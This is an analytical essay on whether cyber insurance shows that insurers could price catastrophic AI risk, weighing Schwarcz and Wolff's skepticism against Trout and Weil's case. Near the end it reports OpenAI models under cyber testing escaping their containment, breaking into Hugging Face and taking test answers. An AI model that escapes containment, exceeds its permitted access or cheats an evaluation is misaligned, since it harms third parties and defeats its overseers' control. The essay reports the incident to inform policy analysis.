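# What cyber insurance shows about pricing catastrophic AI risk

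## How a premium is built and what it can reveal about risk

Cyber insurance pays for losses caused by attacks on computer systems or by their failure. The business is young, and American insurance regulators have collected separate figures on it only since 2015. Attackers also change their methods faster than a record of past losses can build up. Those features have made it interesting to people who work on AI. Some researchers propose that the law require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to insure against the harm their models could do to other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a detailed case for such a requirement. The proposal appeals partly because insurance could provide information about risk. An insurer that stands to lose its own money has to estimate the risk numerically, and a developer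 whose work is more dangerous should pay more for cover. The way insurers set premiums determines how much of that estimate a premium reflects and whether an outsider could work it out from the premium.

### From probability to price

An insurer takes a fixed payment, the premium, and in return promises to cover a specified loss if it happens. The core of the price is the pure premium, which is the amount the insurer expects to pay out on the policy in an average year:

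*pure premium = yearly probability of the loss × insured loss*

Suppose a company faces a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million. The pure premium is $100,000. An insurer that charged only this would soon fail, because it also has to pay its staff, earn a profit, allow for the chance that its 1% is wrong, and hold capital against bad years. The addition for all of this is the loading. One way to set it is through a target loss ratio, the share of premiums that the insurer plans to spend on claims. With a target of 60%:

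*premium = pure premium ÷ target loss ratio = $100,000 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $167,000*

Real losses vary in size, so insurers commonly estimate how often claims arise and what the average claim costs, then multiply the two. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports figures from the insurer Chubb that show why both matter. Among companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, claims fell within a year from about 15 per 100 policies to about 10, while the average claim grew from about $2.2 million to about $4.4 million. Although there were fewer claims, the average loss per policy rose by about a third, from roughly $330,000 to $440,000.

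A single policy like the one in the example is a gamble for the insurer, which in most years pays nothing and in the bad year pays sixty times the premium. A thousand such policies are a business, provided that the losses strike independently. The insurer collects about $167 million, expects ten claims worth $100 million, and in roughly three years out of four will receive between seven and thirteen. (Where one cause can strike many policies together, it needs far more capital, and the loading rises to match.)

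A regulator who sees a premium of $167,000 for $10 million of cover could try to work backwards to the risk. If the insurer aimed at a 60% loss ratio, the implied probability of a $10 million claim is 1%. But a cautious insurer might have aimed at 30%, which implies 0.5%, and one trying to win customers might have accepted 90%, which implies 1.5%. The same premium is therefore consistent with a threefold range of risk. This is a practical difficulty in cyber insurance. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) distinguishes the premium that an actuarial model recommends from the premium that a customer pays, and attributes the difference to competition, the insurer's appetite for risk, and the supply and cost of reinsurance, which insurers buy to pass on part of their own risk.

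The premium also depends on the terms of the contract. A policy limit caps what the insurer will pay. If the company in the example had a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage and bought a policy with a $10 million limit, its pure premium would still be $100,000, although the expected damage would be $10 million a year. Many policies also set a lower limit for each claim. Trout describes a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit whose data breach leads to 50 separate lawsuits. The insurer owes at most $5 million for all of them together.

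An exclusion removes a cause or kind of loss from a policy, so that loss adds nothing to the premium. War is a common exclusion in cyber policies. If a policy doesn't mention a risk, the insurer may have to pay for a loss it probably didn't charge for. Insurers call this silent cover. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say they believe that most of insurers' present exposure to AI agents is silent. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. If they are right about this exposure, insurers probably charge nothing for much of today's AI risk, so there is no premium to study.

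### Market-level, firm-level and tail information

Even a well-documented premium can be informative about one aspect of risk and useless for another. Market-level information is about whether total premiums match future insured losses. Firm-level information is about which policyholders are riskier, and comes from the differences between their premiums. Tail information is about the chance and size of rare, extreme losses.

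To test pricing at the market level, it is enough to compare premiums with claims over several years and see whether the loss ratio stays near its target and whether premiums rise in time when losses do. Testing it at the firm level requires records of individual policyholders, to see whether companies that paid more for the same cover went on to make more or larger claims.

The tail is much harder to check. A loss that insurers should expect once in 200 years had about a 5% chance of occurring in the eleven years from 2015 to 2025, so its absence is almost no evidence of how likely it is. Currat and colleagues report two opposite views that this leaves open. One is that insurers overcharge because they are cautious about the unknown, and the other is that they undercharge because no truly systemic cyber event has happened yet. Any evidence has to be indirect, such as whether separately built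 models of the same portfolio agree, or what reinsurers and investors demand for taking on the most extreme losses.

Premiums can match average losses across a market without reflecting the differences between companies or the risk of a catastrophe that hits them all. Suppose half of the companies holding the thousand policies have a 0.5% chance of the $10 million loss and the other half have a 1.5% chance. An insurer that charges each company $167,000 will still average a 60% loss ratio, but nobody could tell from its premiums which companies are riskier. Now suppose the companies also share a weakness that costs each of them another $10 million once in 200 years on average. This adds $50,000 to each pure premium and, if the insurer still charges $167,000, raises the true expected loss ratio to 90%. But in about nineteen decades out of twenty the shared loss won't occur, and the claims record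 will look the same as it would without the weakness.

The uniform premium also gives companies in the safer half more reason to drop their cover, because their expected loss is $50,000 each, compared with $150,000 for those in the riskier half. As safer companies leave, the average risk of those remaining rises and the insurer has to raise its price, which drives out more of them. This is adverse selection, in which cover attracts the customers most likely to need it and the insurer cannot tell which ones they are. It gives insurers a commercial motive to gather information about individual companies, since an insurer that can identify the safer ones can offer them a better price. Insurers distinguish between companies using rating factors, which are characteristics of the policyholder that affect the premium. Some, such as a company's security controls, bear directly on the risk. Others,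 such as revenue or industry, are proxies that are easy to observe but only loosely related to it.

Insurance also changes behavior. Policyholders have less reason to prevent a loss once somebody else will pay for it, a problem called moral hazard. Trout notes that the potential for it grows with the policy limit. Insurers try to limit it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, by monitoring, by making precautions a condition of cover, and by charging careful customers less. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. In cyber insurance, the outcome is not obvious in advance. Insurers commonly require measures such as multifactor authentication, but Currat and colleagues warn that some companies may rely on their cover instead of improving their defenses.

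For AI, it matters which behavior the premium affects. Economists of accident law distinguish care, which is how cautiously someone does something, from activity, which is how much of it they do. For a driver, care is the caution taken on each mile, and activity is the number of miles driven. For a frontier developer, care would include testing a model before release and guarding it against theft, while activity would be the number and size of the models it trains and how widely people use them. A premium proportional to revenue is a rough charge on activity, so it gives the developer no reward for doing the same amount more safely. Trout considers care harder than activity for an insurer to assess, and therefore harder to encourage.

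### Liability and the reason to buy cover

Much of the harm that concerns AI policy would fall on people with no connection to the developer. Liability insurance covers such harm only to the extent that the developer is legally liable for it. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to an expert group whose draft had suggested that encouraging insurance would by itself lead AI companies to bear the costs they impose on society. A company that does not expect courts to hold it liable has no reason to buy cover. Making the purchase compulsory does not help, because the premium then stops tracking the risk. In the example, if the 1% event would do $10 million of damage to strangers but the victims could recover it in only one case out of five, the pure premium drops to $20,000 even though the danger to the victims is unchanged.

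Weil and Arnold prefer liability to a tax on AI risk because they think nobody can feasibly measure that risk in advance. This is in tension with their hopes for insurance, since an insurer has to attempt the same measurement to set a premium. They concede that the difficulty of modeling some AI risks may limit what insurance can offer.

Even a fully liable company can lose no more than it has. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it might owe. A developer with $1 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $20 billion of harm creates an expected harm of $200 million a year, but its owners' expected loss is only $10 million. Full cover would cost them at least twenty times that loss, so they will not buy it unless the law compels them. If it does, they replace a remote loss, most of which the company would never have paid, with a yearly premium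 that the company can lower by taking more care, as long as the insurer can see that care.

Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong evidence of judgment-proof behavior, and evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce it. In theory, the risk of bankruptcy can also encourage a company to spend on safety, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to its victims. This effect weakens as the accident becomes less likely, so it gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

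It is less clear than the theory suggests how far this applies to the leading AI companies. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers, and asks whether a judgment of that size would bankrupt the largest developers. It would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout expects compulsory cover to correct the judgment-proof problem at smaller developers, but thinks other distortions, such as the race for market share, matter more at the large ones. Even the largest companies would be judgment-proof for harms of a trillion dollars, but insurers could not cover those harms either. The surplus behind all US property and casualty insurance, meaning the capital available to absorb unexpected losses, is about $1.1 trillion.

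Whether insurers would offer a given kind of cover at all is a question with its own literature, much of which goes back to a set of criteria from Berliner (1982). Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense the original eight into six:

- The loss happens by chance.
- Insurers can assess its probability and severity.
- Losses are independent of one another, so that pooling works.
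- The largest possible loss has a bound.
- Some premium is acceptable to both the buyer and the insurer.
- The policyholder does not bring the loss about on purpose, and moral hazard stays in check.

Insurers sell cover for risks that don't meet all the criteria on this list. Cyber risk meets at least two of them poorly, because loss data are scarce and quickly go out of date, and because many companies depend on the same software and cloud providers.

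### Cyber insurance in outline

A cyber policy usually covers both the policyholder's own losses and claims by others. The policyholder's own losses include the cost of investigating and cleaning up after an incident, income lost while systems are down, ransoms, and the cost of restoring data. Claims by others arise mainly from leaked personal data and network security failures, and many policies also pay regulators' fines where the law allows. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *An Introduction to Cyber* (2023), stand-alone policies developed largely because insurers began excluding cyber losses from property, crime and liability policies. Most of the new policies filled those gaps and covered some losses from privacy breaches, and in the early years they focused on liability to third parties. Currat and colleagues attribute North America's lead, about two thirds of world premiums,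 to its early laws on data breaches and to the same tightening of older policies. Ransomware, which criminals use to lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, has since become the leading source of claims.

The cyber insurance market is still small. Hinton, citing the US state regulators' annual report, puts US premiums at about $9.46 billion for 2025, up 3.5% on the year. *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that insurers based in the United States wrote nearly $7.5 billion of this, compared with $2.75 billion in 2020. The latest rise in that domestic figure may only reflect a change in where business is recorded. AM Best, a rating agency cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026), attributes it to one insurer, Beazley, moving business into the country from an offshore company. Munich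 Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) estimates worldwide premiums at nearly $15 billion in 2025 and forecasts about $28 billion by 2030, which would require growth of some 13% a year. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* forecasts growth of only about 4% between 2026 and 2027, to $17.1 billion. Most cyber losses remain uninsured. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers about 1% of them worldwide. They also give a range for total losses of around $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year, but premiums of $15 billion could cover 1% of losses only if the total is near the bottom of that range.

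## The case that AI premiums would fall back on proxies and exclusions

American officials once expected cyber insurance to make computer systems safer as well as pay for their failures. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to ask what was slowing the market's growth. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), both government and industry thought insurers were better placed than regulators to improve security. Insurers handled the claims, so they would see which security measures worked. They could then offer discounts for those measures and update their requirements at each annual renewal, while a single government rule might take years.

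Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, think the market grew without delivering the security. They expect liability insurance for AI to go the same way. They argued this in a paper of August 2025 and in two shorter versions, the essay above and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which shares the paper's main title. Their case rests on six claims about cyber insurance:

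- Most incidents go unreported, so insurers know little about how often they happen or what they cost.
- Attackers adapt to new defenses, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones.
- Insurers rely on questionnaires, which miss how well a company has set up its safeguards.
- Insurers lack good evidence about which safeguards work best.
- Competition discourages insurers from assessing customers more intrusively.
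- Companies everywhere depend on a few software and cloud suppliers, so one failure could cause more damage than insurers can cover.

All six claims are empirical and can be checked against insurers' records and policy wordings. Schwarcz and Wolff extend them to AI by analogy. Because insurers have paid few AI claims so far, the argument that each problem will be at least as bad for AI rests mainly on the nature of the technology. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will base premiums on proxies such as revenue and industry, exclude or cap the largest losses, and do more to limit their clients' liability than to reduce the risk.

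### The earlier argument against regulation by insurance

Schwarcz had already made a broader version of this case with Kenneth Abraham, another scholar of insurance law, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They criticize what they call the "regulation thesis", which Trout defines as the claim that insurance can, despite moral hazard, reduce harm more than liability, markets and self-interest would without it. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that insurers work to limit moral hazard, but they think most of this work only limits the harm that insurance itself causes.

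Insurers' requirements can reduce their customers' losses and still leave those losses higher than they would be without insurance. Suppose an uninsured company has a 1% chance each year of a $10 million loss. Once insured, it becomes less careful, and the chance rises to 1.5%. The insurer then requires better controls, which lower the chance to 1.2%. The insurer has cut the expected annual loss from $150,000 to $120,000, but without insurance it would have been $100,000. Evidence that insurers' requirements reduce claims among their own customers therefore doesn't settle whether insurance reduces losses overall. To settle that, researchers would have to compare those customers with similar uninsured companies.

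Trout notes that nobody denies insurance sometimes reduces harm on balance. The disagreement is about how often, how much and under what conditions. Whether insurers will sell AI cover at all is a separate question, and Abraham himself is optimistic about it. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he and Catherine Sharkey predict that worries about the insurability of AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that affirmative AI cover will start small and grow, as cyber cover did. But a large market could still charge careful and careless developers the same price.

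### Missing and outdated loss data

The first cyber policies mostly covered data breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute this to state reporting laws, starting with California's in 2002, which gave insurers some data for pricing. Companies had no general duty to report ransomware, espionage or attacks that overload a website, and most kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation. The history fits the claim that reporting makes cover possible, but demand is another explanation. The same laws told people that thieves had their data, and many of them sued, which gave companies a reason to buy cover. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study, which Schwarcz and Wolff cite, put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

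Insurers later built their own claims records, but attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many responded by doubling or tripling premiums.

Companies have similar reasons to hide AI failures, so the public record consists mainly of failures that caused visible harm or led to a lawsuit. Some harms may also be impossible to trace to an AI model. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that a model was involved. The victim then cannot sue the model's developer, so the harm does not raise the developer's premium.

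The analogy is weaker where it depends on attackers adapting. Nearly all the cyber incidents that Schwarcz and Wolff discuss are deliberate, but many AI failures are accidents, with no attacker to change tactics when a company improves its defenses. They grant that this could in theory make AI losses easier to predict, but doubt that it will in practice because the technology and its uses change so quickly. They make an exception for narrow fields where companies have used AI for some time. A few insurers have sold performance guarantees for AI systems in such fields for years.

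Schwarcz and Wolff also exempt some AI risks from their argument, with car crashes as their main example. In the interview *Managing AI Risks*, Wolff (2026) explains that crashes are frequent and hard to hide, that almost all of them reach an insurer, and that it is obvious when software was driving. Drivers also have to buy insurance, so an insurer's refusal to cover an unsafe vehicle would matter. AI-enabled medical devices may be similarly suitable. Disinformation is far less suitable, since nobody can easily count its victims or tell how much of it AI produced. Rare catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with AI, leave too few incidents to build a model on. Self-driving cars carry some catastrophic risk too. Wolff raises the possibility that someone could take control of many vehicles and crash them deliberately, and years of ordinary accident data would not help an insurer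 price that risk.

Some AI risks fall between these extremes, such as chatbots that fail to alert anyone about a suicidal user, and agents that place unwanted orders or send money to the wrong account. Schwarcz and Wolff group these with the risks that are hard to model, which seems too pessimistic for some of them. A misdirected payment has a date, an amount and a victim who is likely to complain, so in those respects it is more like a car crash than a biological attack.

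### Why premiums would follow revenue

A company can truthfully tell an insurer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly. It can also say that it uses multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but forget that some old accounts lack it. An insurer would have to test the systems to find these problems. Testing takes expertise and money, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that brokers and customers press insurers to keep the assessment simple. An insurer that insists on a thorough inspection risks losing the customer to a competitor that only asks for a completed form.

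Insurers also struggle to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they supply to oversee an investigation sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the record and use it in court. So insurers may require common measures such as firewalls without knowing how much each one helps.

Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers therefore base premiums on revenue and industry. This can seriously weaken a company's incentive to invest in security. Suppose a company with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss could halve that chance by spending $40,000 a year on security. Its expected loss would fall by $50,000 a year, so an uninsured company would have reason to spend the money. If a fully insured company with a revenue-based premium spent it, the insurer would get the $50,000 saving. If the policy left a fifth of every loss with the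 company, the company would save only $10,000. Real companies also suffer damage that no policy pays for, such as lost customers, so some incentive remains.

Premiums set by proxies may still be informative, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude measures may be enough to keep insurers solvent. But they expect AI premiums to reveal little about which developers are safer, because an AI system is harder to assess than an ordinary computer network and experts agree on little beyond the general value of audits, transparency and testing.

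The surveys they cite in support are less decisive. The consultancy Accenture found that only 20% of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. IBM found that 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97% of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. Missing access controls are a basic fault that an insurer could look for. They may even be a useful rating factor, depending on how many of the companies without a breach lacked them too.

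The claim about competition is the hardest to apply to AI by analogy, because it is about how many insurers compete for the same customers and on what terms, and the law can change both.

### Concentration and exclusions

An insurer can protect itself against hurricanes by selling policies in several regions. This helps much less in cyber insurance, because companies in every region and industry use Windows or Amazon's cloud. Insurers have at times asked the government to take on part of the catastrophic risk, but it has been unclear which events would qualify and what the government would want in return. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers meanwhile exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and strictly limit how much cyber cover they sell.

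A small number of companies supply the AI models that most others use, so a fault in one model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to respond with exclusions and caps, as they did in cyber. Insurers have already begun to seek AI exclusions, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of these requests. But in her interview the same month, Wolff said that most insurers had not excluded AI from their general liability policies.

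A developer remains liable for losses that its policy excludes, so a narrow policy does not by itself make the developer careless about them. But Schwarcz and Wolff suspect that when insurers avoid large policies, some companies will disregard catastrophic risks altogether, even though they could be held liable.

### Reducing liability instead of risk

A liability insurer pays only when somebody makes a successful claim, so it saves money if accidents become less likely or if victims become less likely to win compensation. Suppose an accident has a 1% yearly chance of doing $10 million of damage, and the victims would recover their losses in half of the cases. The pure premium is $50,000. Halving either the chance of the accident or the victims' chance of recovering their losses reduces it to $25,000, so the insurer will tend to prefer whichever is cheaper to do.

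Schwarcz and Wolff believe that cyber insurers have mostly cut their losses by limiting clients' legal liability rather than by preventing incidents. Insurers bring in lawyers soon after an incident to shield the findings from use in court, while the client's preventive controls change little. AI insurers might likewise encourage early legal advice and safeguards that look good to a judge or regulator without making the system safer. Better data alone would not remove this incentive, because even an insurer that could measure every developer's risk perfectly would save money by defeating valid claims. Its premiums would then fall without any reduction in harm.

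### Reporting rules before liability

Schwarcz and Wolff want the law to require reports of AI harms early, along with audits and tests, instead of relying on liability and insurance. They approve of California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. The law caps the fine at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

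They admit that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require and how to prevent catastrophes. This weakens their case for compulsory audits and tests, since an auditor also needs to know what good protection looks like. Their case for reporting is stronger because a government can require reports even from uninsured companies and, unlike an insurer, doesn't risk losing customers by asking. Reports could also show which safeguards fail, although they would neither stop attackers from adapting nor provide data on a catastrophe that has never happened.

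Wolff's article for Tufts Now, *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), is more hopeful about insurance than the 2025 essays. She writes that cyber insurers became better at recommending safeguards as data accumulated, and that disclosure rules could help insurers price and manage a wider range of AI risks.

The United States has been slow to apply this lesson to cyber risk itself. President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, twenty years after California's breach law. Once its rules take effect, companies in critical sectors will have to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026) gives an estimate of 316,244 affected organizations under the rules CISA proposed in April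 2024.

In October 2025, Schwarcz and Wolff expected the reporting duty to begin in 2026. CISA missed its legal deadline for a final rule that month, then missed a September 2026 target reported in Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. When the law firm Wiley Rein published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that month, the final text was not public, and companies were still disputing the rule's scope and its overlap with other reporting laws. On November 10, Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the review was still pending and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

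The reports' usefulness to insurers will depend on what CISA asks and what it releases. Mascellino describes a new voluntary reporting form that classifies the attacker's methods in more detail. To price safeguards, insurers would also need to know which ones the victim had. CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure, which should make companies more willing to submit them. But insurers will learn little from protected reports unless the agency publishes usable statistics.

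## The case that insurers could price AI risk usefully

Defenders of AI insurance accept much of what Schwarcz and Wolff say about cyber insurance, including that insurers have struggled to tell safer companies from riskier ones. They also agree that an AI catastrophe could cost more than insurers can pay. But they think an imprecise premium can still be useful, and that cyber insurers could have avoided some of their problems.

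Several of these defenders have a commercial interest in the question. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), though he says that the company did not fund his paper. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that AIUC develops the standards, audits and risk models that insurers need to price AI risk. Trout is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which he wrote with AIUC's founders, employees of insurers and brokers, and many academics. One of the academics, the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues separately for compulsory insurance. The main works on this side are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

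### Insurers compared with paid auditors

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier AI developers to hire licensed private auditors to check their safety. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors, who would have a reason to be lenient. He compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies could shop for a credit-rating agency that would approve their securities.

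He would give the job to insurers. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates a developer's risk, and loses the customer if it overestimates it. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and its assessor puts the chance at 1%. An insurer covering the whole loss would undercharge by $5 million a year, while an auditor on a fixed fee would lose nothing directly. The insurer could hire the same auditor, who would then work for a client that loses money when the auditor is wrong. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to judge which AI models were safe.

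The argument's weakness is that the insurer may not discover its mistake for a long time. In the example, a decade has about a four in five chance of passing without a claim, and meanwhile the low price attracts customers. Trout notes a suggestion that underwriters may knowingly undercharge for risks whose claims arrive years later, because their successors will bear the losses. Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with fire insurers' backing. But fires were common, so those insurers could learn from their claims much faster than an insurer of rare AI accidents could.

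Schwarcz and Wolff stress that insurers lack the data to price AI risk. Weil answers that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to cover a loss, not the loss's exact probability, and that it can set the price high where there is little evidence. Insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of losses. For AI, Weil would base premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests, and how widely the developer deploys its models. Policies would last a year and cover the developer as a whole. A new frontier training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment.

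He also expects insurers to charge more when a risk is hard to assess, which would give developers a reason to be open. Suppose an insurer examines one developer thoroughly and estimates its yearly chance of a $10 million loss at between 1% and 1.4%. A second developer allows little access, so the insurer can only estimate its chance at between 0.5% and 4%. If the insurer charges for the top of each range, the first developer pays $140,000 before expenses and the second pays $400,000. The second can lower its premium by giving the insurer more access.

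This surcharge is mainly a tax on opacity, though Weil calls it a tax on opacity and misalignment, because the second developer may be the safer of the two. If nobody knows how to test for a particular danger, both developers will pay extra for it and neither can reduce the charge by being more open. The surcharge also makes premiums harder for outsiders to interpret, since a high premium could mean that the developer is dangerous or that the insurer knows little about it.

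Weil concedes that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because insurers are judgment-proof too. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion in capital, and a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is at most $2 million. For such risks, he says, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. Any information about extreme risks would come from those disclosures, not the premium.

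### What a crude premium can do

Trout argues that premiums would discourage excessive activity even if they were based on the proxies that Schwarcz and Wolff expect, because a developer that did more would pay more. He thinks this matters because competition is probably pushing developers to release products faster and more widely than is good for society. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout adds that premiums would make the industry start paying now for damage that may be years away.

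How much this would slow a developer depends on the size of the premium. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover would cost about 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year. For a $300 million limit, that is $18 million to $30 million. Weil argues that an industry raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford its premiums, but for the same reason the premiums may not change its plans. For a developer spending $10 billion a year, $30 million is 0.3% of spending. Trout would prefer a $2 billion limit, under a legal duty confined to a few developers and to catastrophic risks. At the 10% rate, that would cost the same developer $200 million a year, or 2% of its spending. To restrain its activity, the premium would have to be much larger or rise steeply as the developer expanded.

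Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, even if they can't say how much the safeguard is worth. Cyber insurers did this with multifactor authentication. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. He is encouraged that cyber insurers have agreed on several basic controls even though attackers keep changing their methods. In his 2026 article, he also reports that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, which partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint about self-reporting.

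Such conditions set a minimum standard, but they don't distinguish between the companies that meet it. They may also do little good if, as Schwarcz and Wolff argue, insurers don't know which safeguards work. Trout concedes that insurers lose a critical tool when they can't price differences between companies' technology. He accepts that cyber insurers' profits come partly from exclusions and low limits, and that those profits are weak evidence that insurers price each company's risk accurately.

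### Whether cyber insurers could have avoided their problems

Trout and colleagues blame many of cyber insurance's problems on insurers' failure to cooperate. Insurers kept their incident data to themselves, were slow to agree on minimum security controls, and worded their policies so differently that buyers struggled to compare them. They argue that this led to narrow cover, low limits, disputed claims and unstable premiums. Cyber insurance policies cover only 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach.

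American antitrust law has an exemption that allowed insurers to pool claims data, but they held back because they hoped their own data would give them an advantage in pricing. Several large insurers finally formed CyberAcuView, a partnership that combines members' data and shares the analysis with them, in 2021, when the surge in ransomware was already well under way. Trout and colleagues think that if reinsurers had insisted on minimum controls earlier, multifactor authentication would have spread sooner and reduced the surge. This is plausible but hard to test, because the attackers might have changed their methods. Trout's own paper attributes the surge largely to the pandemic, which pushed employees into remote work before companies had secured it.

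Medicine offers a better-documented precedent. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anesthesiologists and their insurers began pooling confidential claims and using them to develop safer practices. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who adopted these practices got premium discounts of 15% to 25%, and deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. They present the claims project as a major cause of the improvement, though not the only one. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because a death under anesthesia is hard to overlook and surgical patients don't try to defeat the precautions.

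They expect data sharing to be easier for AI than it was for cyber. Much of the data, such as how often a model makes things up, would neither help attackers nor reveal personal information. Data on AI also go out of date within months, so an insurer gains little by hoarding them. But a shared database would go out of date just as quickly, so it would help with pricing only if companies reported incidents promptly and insurers changed their prices more than once a year.

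Trout and colleagues concede that they expect insurers to keep competing over data by default, and they doubt that developers will ever volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation. They therefore want governments to require reports of severe incidents, much as Schwarcz and Wolff do. They also acknowledge that antitrust law makes it harder for insurers to agree on wording and minimum controls, so they look to reinsurers, industry bodies and regulators to take the lead. This suggests that cyber insurers could probably have avoided their failures only with outside pressure, if at all.

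Their plan is also mainly for companies that build or use AI agents on top of other developers' models. Insurers can spread the risk among these companies because there are enough of them, whereas there are only a few frontier developers. They regard losses above roughly $50 billion, such as those from a biological attack planned with AI, as nearly impossible for private companies to insure.

### Whether ordinary precautions also prevent catastrophes

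All sides agree that private insurance can't cover the worst losses, but Weil argues that it could reduce them indirectly. In his view, insurable losses and catastrophes call for largely the same precautions, such as guarding models against theft, containing them during tests and monitoring what agents do. His example is a breach in July 2026.

OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing how well its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block such behavior. The models had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages and used it to reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test, then broke into its systems and took them. According to the Washington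 Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an investigation by the research institute METR found that the attack lasted six days.

The breach supports Weil's argument up to a point. Stronger containment and closer monitoring could have protected Hugging Face, and would also make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape. OpenAI tightened its controls afterward and accepted slower research. But an insurer would only want as much protection as the insured losses justify. Suppose a breach that costs others $50 million has a 20% chance of happening each year, and stricter containment would halve that chance but cost $40 million a year in delayed research. The insurer would save only $5 million a year on average. If the same containment also halved a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage, it would prevent another $50 million a year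 in expected harm. The containment would then be worth its cost to society, but the premium would give the developer little reason to pay for it.

The insured loss may also be small because the victim decides not to sue. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies worked together on the investigation. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the affair was costing OpenAI millions. But liability insurance does not cover damage to a policyholder's own reputation, so a serious containment failure could produce few claims or none. A premium based on revenue would also have reflected the danger poorly, because one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell.

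The two goals may sometimes conflict. An insurer worried about breaches could forbid tests with the safeguards switched off, but developers use such tests to find out how dangerous a model is. A developer that stopped running them might have fewer accidents but know less about its worst risks.

Other catastrophes would not involve a breach. Someone could use a publicly available model to plan a biological attack, and better containment during testing would not prevent it. Many of the lawsuits that Trout and colleagues describe concern false statements by AI systems or deaths linked to those systems. Insurers would have good reason to work on those problems first, and a developer could earn a lower premium by solving them without reducing its catastrophic risk. Weil's overlap is most convincing for accidents in which a developer loses control of its own system.

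### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

- Did cyber premiums keep pace with claims, and how much of insurers' profit came from accurate pricing as opposed to exclusions and low limits?
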